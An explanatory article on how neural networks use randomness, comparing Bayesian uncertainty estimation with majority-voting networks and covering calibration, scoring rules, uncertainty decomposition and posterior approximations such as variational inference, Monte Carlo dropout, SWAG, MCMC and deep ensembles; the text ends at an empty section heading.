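# Randomness in neural networks for estimating uncertainty and for majority voting

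## What can a neural network use randomness for?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. The output also depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data, a set of examples with known answers. If the weights then stay fixed and nothing else varies, the network is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

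Engineers can also supply a network with fresh random numbers, run it many times on the same input and combine the results, either to estimate uncertainty or to choose an answer by vote. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, fitted to the training data. Each run draws weights from this distribution, and the spread of the predictions gives an estimate of their uncertainty. A voting network gives its most frequent output over several runs, which can be right more often than the output of a single run.

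From the outside, a network that uses randomness to estimate uncertainty is hard to tell apart from one that uses it for majority voting, because we run both repeatedly with different random numbers. To compare them, we need a notation that covers both and a way to check whether a stated confidence is reliable.

### Class probabilities

A network that sorts inputs into classes first computes one score per class. The usual last step, the softmax function, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox become class probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest of these as the network's confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that its answer (here,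 cat) is correct.

A network that outputs class probabilities can still be deterministic. If it gives 0.67 for cat on an image, it gives 0.67 every time it runs on that image, rather than answering "cat" in two runs out of three. The 0.67 is a computed output, and only a comparison with the true answers can show whether it works as a probability.

### Where random numbers can enter

One function covers all the cases:

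f(x; w, r)

Here x is the input, w is everything that training has fixed, and r is the seed, by which we mean the random numbers that the network receives from outside when it runs. (Programmers often use "seed" for the starting value of a random number generator instead.) The seed depends on neither the input nor the training data. The function f returns the list of class probabilities, and fₖ(x; w, r) is the probability for class k. A sample is one run with one draw of r. In a deterministic network, r has no effect.

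A neural network often uses randomness before it makes any prediction. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data end with different values of w. Some older methods also keep part of the model fixed at its random starting values. *Coin-Flipping Neural Networks* (Sieradzki, Hodos et al., 2022) points out that such methods use randomness to generate a function that is itself deterministic. It puts ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, in the same class, but adds that an ensemble can be viewed as an approximation to a network with randomness at prediction time. Combining the outputs of all the networks in an ensemble of ten gives the same result every time, but if r picks one of them at random for each run, the ensemble becomes a random network with ten possible outcomes.

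Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Normally, dropout ends with training, so the finished network is deterministic. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training, so each prediction uses a new random selection of units, and r is the list of which units are on and off.

A network can also randomize its weights more directly at prediction time. Suppose training has given a weight a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On each run, the network draws a number from the standard normal distribution, say −1.5, and uses 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.65 as the weight. The mean and standard deviation are part of w, which contains everything learned from the data, and the −1.5 is part of r. Many Bayesian neural networks work like this. A hypernetwork is a more flexible design in which a second network, the generator,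 takes r as input and outputs all the weights of the first.

Finally, r can be an extra input. The network receives the photograph and a few random numbers, and it processes both with the same weights on every run. Sieradzki and colleagues' definition allows all of these arrangements, including random inputs and random weights together.

In language models, which write text one piece at a time, randomness can also enter when each piece is chosen. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the variability of their output to four places: the input, the parameters (weights), the probabilities for the next piece of text, and the decoding that turns those probabilities into text. When decoding picks each piece at random according to its probability, r is the series of random numbers used for those picks.

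After S samples with seeds r₁ to r_S, there are two obvious ways to combine the results. One is to average the class probabilities:

p̄ₖ(x) = [fₖ(x; w, r₁) + … + fₖ(x; w, r_S)] / S

The other way to combine the samples is to record only the top class of each and count the votes. The vote share vₖ(x) is the fraction of the S samples whose top class is k. Voting networks use this method, whereas Bayesian networks normally use averaging.

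### Confidence or accuracy

Sieradzki and colleagues write that Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout use randomness to estimate confidence, while their own "coin-flipping" networks, which are voting networks, use it to improve accuracy. They add that one could also calculate confidence estimates for a coin-flipping network, but that they were not interested in doing so in that paper. Their experiments therefore do not show how good a voting network's confidence estimates are.

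Bayesian and coin-flipping networks are built differently in some ways because they serve different purposes. A Bayesian network needs a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, from which the network samples. A coin-flipping network needs no explicit prior. Its training scores the combined result of several samples, so individual samples can be wrong as long as amplification, which means repeating a random procedure to raise the chance of a right answer, makes up for their mistakes. This training produces whatever distribution helps the vote, even if it doesn't describe anyone's knowledge of the weights.

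The same source of randomness can be used to estimate uncertainty or to vote. Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's confidence by leaving dropout, which randomly switches units off, on at prediction time. Sieradzki and colleagues also left dropout on in a standard image classifier, but trained and used it as a voting network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 50.9% for the deterministic version to 60.2%.

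### How to score a stated confidence

Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence. A network is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are right, and underconfident if it is lower. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that a network can be overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

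The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The calibration gap of a bin is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the average confidence in it and the fraction of its predictions that are right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions it holds:

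ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |fraction right − average confidence|

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the size of the bins. A useless network can also have an excellent ECE. For example, if half of all photographs show cats and half show dogs, a network that answers "cat, 0.5" to every photograph has an ECE of zero.

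Scoring rules avoid this by penalizing each prediction according to its stated probability and the outcome. The two most common are the Brier score and the log loss, and lower is better for both. For an event with stated probability p that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the Brier score is (p − y)². The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

If a network makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and seven are right, the calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. For the Brier score, the event being predicted is "this answer is correct". Each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the network had stated 0.7 each time, the right answers would have scored 0.09 and the wrong ones 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The table adds two other confidence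 levels, the log loss (with natural logarithms) and, for comparison, the absolute difference |p − y|.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | Log loss | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier score and the log loss are both lowest at 0.7, the true rate. The plain distance keeps falling until 1.0, so a forecaster trying to minimize it would do best to claim certainty, despite being wrong three times in ten.

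Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the general principle. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability to be q can expect no lower penalty from stating anything else, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the event happens with probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

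q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero exactly when p = q. In the example, this term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.21. The log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes it infinite.

With more than two classes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all classes. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, then divide this sum by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

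Networks usually train on the log loss, which rewards honest probabilities, but they can still end up overconfident. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 the average confidence of a small five-layer network, a design from 1998, was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but heavily overconfident. Their explanation is that a large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, and can then lower the log loss further only by raising its confidence. That confidence is justified on the training data but not on new inputs, where the network makes many more mistakes. Such overconfidence is a major reason to estimate confidence in another way, for example from a distribution over weights.

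### Two kinds of uncertainty

Reporting confidence accurately cannot remove the remaining penalty of 0.21 in the example. Only better answers could lower it, and whether better answers are possible depends on why the network was uncertain.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. For example, recording another thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a network trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat fails on many cats, and the remedy is to train it on more pictures of cats. According to *JUCAL* (2026), somebody who knew the exact probability of every outcome for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, and any remaining uncertainty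 would be aleatoric.

Researchers dispute how cleanly aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that popular definitions contradict each other even in toy examples. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, is inconsistent with the usual way of measuring it.

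A single list of class probabilities mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A deterministic network may give 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, or because it was trained on too few similar animals. Repeated samples carry more information than one list, but they also add variation unrelated to the photograph. If a network ignored its input and its answer of cat or dog depended only on r, its samples could disagree as much as is possible with two classes, even on clear photographs. Disagreement between samples is evidence of missing knowledge only if training has made the amount of disagreement depend on how well the data determine the answer.

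## How does a Bayesian neural network turn uncertain weights into a confidence?

Many different sets of weights can usually fit the same training examples about equally well and still give different answers on a new input. Ordinary training keeps one of these sets, whereas a Bayesian neural network gives each a probability that depends on how well it fits the data, and uses those probabilities to average their predictions. Sampled sets of weights therefore disagree most on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer.

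Gillis and Trappenberg trace the approach to David MacKay and Radford Neal. MacKay published a practical Bayesian framework for neural networks in 1992, and in 1995 Neal used a sampling method from physics to draw weights from their distribution.

### From prior to posterior

In this section, w stands for the weights used in a single run, which the network draws with the help of the seed r.

Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, describe a Bayesian probability, such as the prior p(w), as a degree of belief, which can apply to a fixed but unknown number and can differ between people with different prior knowledge. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. If the labels are independent of each other once the inputs and weights are known, it is a product over the n training examples:

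p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The divisor p(D), called the evidence, is the numerator summed over all possible weights, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary training minimizes the log loss. Summed over the training examples, this loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood p(D | w), so training searches for the single set of weights with the highest likelihood.

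A classifier with one weight is enough to show how this works. It sorts inputs into class 0 and class 1, and the probability of class 1 is

p(y = 1 | x, w) = sigmoid(wx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

Large values of x point to class 1 if w is positive and to class 0 if w is negative. Suppose the training data leave three possible values of w, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, each with a posterior probability of 1/3.

Now we add a new training example with x = 1 and label 1. The current posterior serves as the prior for this update. We multiply each probability by the likelihood of the new label and divide by the sum of the products, which is 0.678.

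| Weight | Probability before | Likelihood of the label | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.924 | 0.308 | 0.45 |

The example makes −0.5 less likely but does not rule it out. An example with x = 10 and label 1 would be much stronger evidence against it. The weight −0.5 gives that label a probability of only 0.007, so the weight's probability would fall from 0.33 to 0.003. An example with x = 0 would not change the probabilities of the weights, because all three give both labels a probability of 0.5 there.

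### From posterior to prediction

To predict the label of a new input, a Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If we go back to the three equally probable weights, the integral is a plain average.

| Weight | Probability of class 1 at x = 1 | Probability of class 1 at x = 10 |
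|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.67 |

At x = 10, a network with the single weight w = 1 would give class 1 a probability of 0.99995, so it would expect to be wrong in about one of 22,000 such cases. The Bayesian average is only 0.67, because a third of the posterior lies on a weight that gives the opposite answer with near certainty. As x grows, the single weight's probability approaches 1, while the average approaches 2/3.

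The confidence is lower only because the network averages the predictions rather than the weights. The weights −0.5, 1 and 2.5 average to 1, so averaging them first and then making one prediction would also give 0.99995.

A real network has too many weights for the integral to be computed directly. The standard solution is to draw S sets of weights from the posterior and average their predictions. This average is the p̄ of the previous section, and it approximates the integral. In the example at x = 10, a single sample's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.47, so an average over 100 samples is typically off by about 0.05 and an average over 10,000 by about 0.005. As the number of samples grows, the average converges to 0.67.

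Randomness is only a way of computing the integral. With three weights, we can do the sum by hand without random numbers, and the exact predictive distribution is a deterministic function of the input. Extra samples make the average more precise, but they do not make the network more confident or reduce the spread of the individual predictions. That spread depends on the posterior, which only more data can change.

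### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The Bayesian confidence is almost the same at x = 1 and x = 10, but for different reasons. Each of the three weights gives an uncertain prediction at x = 1 and a nearly certain one at x = 10, where these predictions contradict each other. A standard formula distinguishes the two cases.

It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

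H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The entropy of the predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy, usually called the expected entropy, is the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew the right weights. The mutual information is the rest of the total uncertainty. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the label from the weights, which equals how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the label. It is zero only if all plausible weights give the same prediction.

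At x = 1, the three predictions have entropies of 0.66, 0.58 and 0.27, with an average of 0.50. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.63, which leaves about 0.12 for the mutual information. The same calculation for other inputs gives the following values in nats, up to rounding:

| Input | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
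| x = 10 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Most researchers read the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. That reading works well in this example. One more labelled example at x = 1 would move the prediction there from 0.68 to 0.75 or 0.52, depending on the label, while one at x = 10 would move the prediction there from 0.67 to 0.997 or 0.007. Mutual information is therefore a natural way to choose which inputs to label next, a task called active learning. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites its success in this task, and in detecting mistakes and unusual inputs, as a reason to use it despite its known drawbacks.

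A small number of samples gives only a coarse estimate of the mutual information. Suppose we draw three samples from a posterior with many possible weights, and each is almost certain of one of two classes. The estimated mutual information is about 0 if all three agree and about 0.64 nats if they split two to one. Values in between cannot occur. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with N samples, the expected entropy and the mutual information constrain each other whenever the expected entropy is below ln 2 / N, which is 0.23 nats for three samples and 0.07 for ten. They also trained groups of networks on small images and found that the mutual information made up a larger share of the total uncertainty with more networks, and a smaller share, down to about 20%, when each network was larger and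 more confident.

### Do the two terms deserve their names?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the two terms do not properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even with unlimited samples. They mainly object that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

Mutual information can be higher for a coin we know more about. If we know nothing about a coin, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.19 nats, and most of the uncertainty, 0.50 nats, counts as aleatoric. If we know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the highest possible value.

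Another objection is that the expected entropy depends on what the network has not yet learned. In the one-weight example at x = 1, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.66, 0.58 or 0.27 nats, depending on which weight is right. The expected entropy of 0.50 is an average of these values and equals none of them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats both terms as estimates, one of the uncertainty that infinite data would leave and the other of the uncertainty it would remove. It shows that these estimates can be far off even in simple models where exact Bayesian inference is possible.

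Wimmer and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets. More training data do not make the images clearer, so the aleatoric term should not fall. But in three out of four cases, it started high and fell as the training set grew.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that critics are really objecting to a choice of loss. The entropy split follows from scoring predictions by the log loss. Scoring them by squared error, as the Brier score does, gives a split into variances instead. For two classes, where p is the probability of class 1 under one set of weights and p̄ is the average, it is

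p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

In the one-weight example at x = 10, the two terms on the right are 0.002 and 0.219, so disagreement accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty under the variance split too.

The choice of loss does settle one of the complaints. Wimmer and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if all plausible probabilities shift by the same amount. Mutual information changes, from 0.027 nats if the probability of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, to 0.030 if it could be anything from 0.45 to 0.85. The variance is the same in both cases.

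*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a variance-based split to avoid the problems with mutual information. But this does not solve the problem of the two coins. The variance is 0.25 for the coin that has either two heads or two tails, and only 0.083 for the coin about which we know nothing.

No measure can meet all of the requirements in their strict form. Wimmer and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to be highest when every probability is equally plausible. They also want it to increase whenever the plausible probabilities spread out further around the same mean. The plausible probabilities for the coin with two heads or two tails have the same mean as those for the unknown coin but are more spread out. Its epistemic uncertainty would therefore have to be higher than the unknown coin's, which is already the maximum under the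 first requirement.

In their reply, Alamri and colleagues explain where the numbers come from, but they do not justify the usual names, and they avoid calling mutual information epistemic. The formula does not include additional data, so it cannot guarantee that more data would help. In Young's proof, mentioned in the previous section, all training examples come from a place where they carry no information about the question. The one-weight classifier behaves the same way. A million more examples at x = 0 would leave the mutual information at x = 10 at 0.62 nats, while a single example at x = 10 would reduce it to about 0.015 on average.

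The expected entropy can also overstate aleatoric uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and found that the smallest, with one or two hidden units, were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The extra uncertainty looked aleatoric because more data did not remove it, but larger networks did. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that what looks like irreducible noise under one model can be structure that a richer model can learn.

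The mutual information is safest to interpret literally, as the disagreement between the predictions of weights that are plausible under the posterior. Whether more data would resolve that disagreement depends on which data we collect.

### When is the confidence calibrated?

Exact Bayesian inference guarantees perfectly calibrated predictions, but only under strong assumptions. The guarantee applies to predictions pooled across many hypothetical worlds, each with its own true weights. The prior must correctly describe how common each set of weights is across these worlds. In every world, the true weights must generate the labels of the training data and of new inputs with exactly the probabilities that the likelihood assigns.

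The proof is short. Let q = p(y = 1 | x, D) be the probability that the network gives to class 1. By definition, q is the fraction of worlds with y = 1 among all the worlds that produced the same training data D. Many different training sets may lead to q = 0.8. The fraction is 0.8 for each of them, so it is also 0.8 for all of them combined. For any value c,

P(y = 1 | q = c) = average of p(y = 1 | x, D) over all D with q = c, which is c

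The new input does not have to resemble the training inputs, as long as the likelihood is also correct there.

The guarantee holds on average over the possible true weights and need not hold for any one of them. For example, if the weights −0.5, 1 and 2.5 have equal prior probabilities and there is no training data, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.67 at x = 10. Class 1 is the right answer in 0.7% of cases if the true weight is −0.5, and in practically all cases if it is 1 or 2.5. These frequencies average 67%, but only one of the weights is the true one for any given user, and none of them gives a frequency near 67%.

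If the prior is wrong, the guarantee fails even as an average. Suppose the true weight is −0.5 in 60% of worlds, 1 in 20% and 2.5 in 20%. The network still gives class 1 a probability of 0.67 at x = 10, but the correct figure is now 0.40. Data can correct this mistake. After one training example at x = 10 with label 1, the network's probability is 0.997, compared with 0.990 under the correct prior. But if the prior gives the true weights a probability of zero, no amount of data can help, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior and their probability stays zero.

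A wrong likelihood can do more damage. Suppose 10% of labels at x = 10 are recording errors, so the label is 1 in 90% of cases. None of the three weights gives a probability of 0.9 there. As examples at x = 10 accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the weight with the lowest average log loss, which is w = 1. Its average loss is 1.0 per example, compared with 2.5 for w = 2.5 and 4.5 for w = −0.5. The network ends up giving label 1 a probability of 0.99995, although that label occurs in only 90% of cases. The samples also come to agree, so the mutual information falls to zero and does not reveal the problem.

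Alamri and colleagues include this kind of error in their theory as a third term they call grounding, which measures the distance between the average prediction and the true probabilities. In the example with recording errors, it is about 0.1 nats. Because grounding depends on the true probabilities, we can detect it only by comparing predictions with known answers, not by analyzing the network's own samples.

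Nobody knows the correct prior over the weights of a large network. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the choice of prior affects the posterior and that researchers have not examined this choice enough. The guarantee also assumes the exact posterior, which can be computed only for the simplest networks, so real Bayesian neural networks have to use an approximation.

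## How is the distribution over weights approximated, and how good is it?

The exact posterior is impractical to compute because Bayes' theorem divides by the evidence, p(D). The numerator, likelihood times prior, is easy to compute for any single set of weights. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) explains that the evidence is hard to compute because it sums this numerator over all possible sets of weights. Even if each weight could take only ten values, the sum for a network with 100 weights would have 10¹⁰⁰ terms, and image classifiers have millions of weights.

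The evidence is the same for all weights, so it cancels when we compare the posterior probabilities of two sets of weights. Most approximations use this fact. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides them into variational inference, which turns the problem into an optimization, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples. Several methods that need less computation start from ordinary training instead.

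### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually a Gaussian, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its shape allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

KL(q ‖ p) = average of ln q(w) − ln p(w), over weights w drawn from q

If p is the posterior, Bayes' theorem splits the divergence into three terms:

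KL(q ‖ posterior) = average of −ln p(D | w) over q + KL(q ‖ prior) + ln p(D)

The last term does not depend on q, so training only needs to minimize the sum of the other two. One is the log loss on the training data, averaged over weights drawn from q, and the other is a penalty for moving q away from the prior. The negative of this sum is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds ln p(D).

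*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used method called Bayes by Backprop. It gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of stored parameters. Each training step draws weights from these distributions, computes the loss on a small batch of examples, and adjusts μ and σ to reduce it. σ shrinks for weights where noise damages the predictions, but the prior term in the loss keeps it from reaching zero. A prediction needs S runs, each with freshly drawn weights.

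A single Gaussian has only one peak, but the posterior of a neural network usually has many. Kim notes that a Gaussian fitted with this objective tends to miss some of them. Suppose the posterior of one weight has two equally likely peaks, ten standard deviations apart. A Gaussian that covers only one of them has a KL divergence of 0.7 nats. The best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of about 3.3 nats, because it places much of its probability in the gap. Minimizing the divergence therefore produces a Gaussian that leaves out half of the posterior.

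Bayes by Backprop also treats the weights as independent of each other, an assumption called mean-field. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this assumption can make the network underconfident on familiar inputs, although researchers long believed that it makes the network overconfident.

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates this result. Each weight has a prior variance of 1. All 20 training examples have the input (0.71, 0.71), and their labels have a noise variance of 1. These examples determine the sum of the weights fairly well, but they contain no information about the difference, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the prediction for this input unchanged. The weights are therefore strongly correlated in the exact posterior, and a mean-field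 Gaussian cannot represent that correlation.

| Variance of the prediction | Prior | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the familiar input (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| At the unfamiliar input (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1 | 0.091 |

The mean-field variance is almost twice the exact value at the familiar input and far too low at the unfamiliar one. The excess at the familiar input grows with the number of weights. If we spread the same input over 1,000 equal weights, the exact variance stays at 0.048, but the mean-field variance rises to 0.98, almost as if there were no training data.

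For linear regression with a prior that treats all weights alike, Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact variance. Their evidence for neural networks is more limited. They fitted a small and a large network to the same simple curve, and the large network was less certain than the small one where there was data.

The optimizer in that test was IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, which Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. It uses the same kind of mean-field Gaussian as Bayes by Backprop but finds the standard deviations differently. IVON estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. With N training examples, it sets

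σ = 1 / √(N × (curvature + δ))

where δ is a small constant that plays the role of the prior. A weight on which the loss depends strongly gets a small σ. Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps two running averages per weight, and IVON keeps two of its own in their place. It therefore costs about as much as Adam, and Shen and colleagues could train a language model with 773 million weights from scratch.

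### Reusing an ordinary training run

Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching units off at prediction time, stores a single set of weights. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted this as variational inference, with a q in which each unit's weights are either their trained values or zero. The method is popular because a network already trained with dropout needs no further training, only S runs per prediction.

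Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions does not shrink as data accumulate, as the spread of a posterior should. Suppose a network is trained to predict a single number from examples that average 10. Its output is the sum of the weights of 100 units, and dropout switches off each unit with a probability of 0.5. Training on the squared error gives every unit a weight of 0.198. The outputs of repeated runs then average 9.9 with a standard deviation of 0.99, however many training examples there are.

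Those figures depend on the dropout rate and the number of units, but not on the number of examples. With a noise variance of 1 and a very broad prior, the exact posterior's standard deviation would be 0.32 after 10 examples and 0.0003 after 10 million, while dropout gives 0.99 in both cases.

The reply is that the dropout rate should be learned too. Concrete dropout, which Gal published with Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall in 2017, includes the rate in the variational objective. The harm that dropout does to the fit adds up over all training examples, while the term that pushes the rate up does not grow with the data. The best rate therefore falls as data accumulate, and the spread falls with it. This answers the objection for networks that learn the rate, but the objection still holds for the common practice of fixing the rate in advance. With a fixed rate, the spread may still show which inputs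 are more uncertain than others, but its absolute size depends partly on the rate the engineer chose.

The Laplace approximation also starts from a trained network. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around them, using the curvature of the negative log posterior there. If the curvature for a weight is 100, its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. Storing one curvature value per weight doubles the memory, and storing the correlations as well takes far more. The common linearized version approximates the class scores as a linear function of small changes in the weights, so a formula gives the distribution of the scores without running the network many times. The Gaussian contains no information about other peaks of the posterior.

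SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) estimates the Gaussian from weights visited during training. After ordinary training, it continues with a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss, and records them at regular intervals. The average of these snapshots becomes the mean of the Gaussian, and their scatter determines its variances and some of its correlations. SWAG needs somewhat more training, and memory for perhaps 20 extra sets of weights. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) left SWAG out of its main analysis because it often failed to collect enough snapshots on small training sets.

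### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It moves randomly from one set of weights to another, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run.

The simplest rule needs only the numerator of Bayes' theorem. In the table for the one-weight classifier, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.244 for w = 1 and 0.126 for w = −0.5. The rule accepts a proposed step from w = 1 to w = −0.5 with a probability of 0.126/0.244, or about 0.52, and always accepts the reverse step.

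Random steps rarely produce useful samples when there are millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead treats the current weights as the position of a particle in a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, follows it over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Each small step requires a pass through the entire training set.

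Stochastic-gradient MCMC is a variant of MCMC that needs less computation. It estimates the slope of the log posterior from a small batch of examples, adds random noise to each update and skips the acceptance test. Without the noise, it would be ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch. Because it skips the test, its samples no longer follow the posterior exactly.

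### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks that have the same design but were trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble of M networks needs about M times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and about M times as much storage, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*.

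Researchers disagree about whether ensembles count as Bayesian. Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2020 that they do, because the members settle on different peaks of the posterior and averaging their predictions approximates the Bayesian average. A Gaussian around one peak may describe that peak better than a single ensemble member does, but networks near the same peak tend to give similar predictions.

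The argument against treating an ensemble as an approximation of the posterior is that nothing in the procedure makes its members follow the posterior. Each member is the result of an optimization, so adding members only shows more accurately where training tends to end. In the one-weight classifier, for example, if the weight can take any value and has a Gaussian prior, the training loss has a single minimum. Every member ends there, so the members don't disagree, however few the data and however broad the posterior. An ensemble can therefore approximate the posterior only where training can end at many different weight values, as it can in large networks.

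Repulsive ensembles train all members together, moving them towards weights with high posterior probability while pushing them apart. The repulsion can act on the members' weights or on their predictions. Repelling predictions prevents members with different weights from giving the same answers.

The table compares the methods for S samples or M members.

| Method | Stored | Drawn for each sample | Training cost |
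|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Mean and spread of each weight | All weights | About one training run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One set of weights | Which units are on | One training run |
| Laplace | One set of weights and curvatures | Weights or class scores | One run, then measuring the curvature |
| SWAG | Average weights and their scatter | All weights | One run and some extra training |
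| MCMC | S sets of weights | Nothing new | From several runs to hundreds of thousands |
| Deep ensemble | M sets of weights | Nothing new | M training runs |

Most of these methods also multiply the computation needed for prediction by S or M. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes two ways to avoid this. One passes means and variances through the network in a single run instead of sampling. The other shares all layers except the last among the members of an ensemble.

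### How close do the approximations come?

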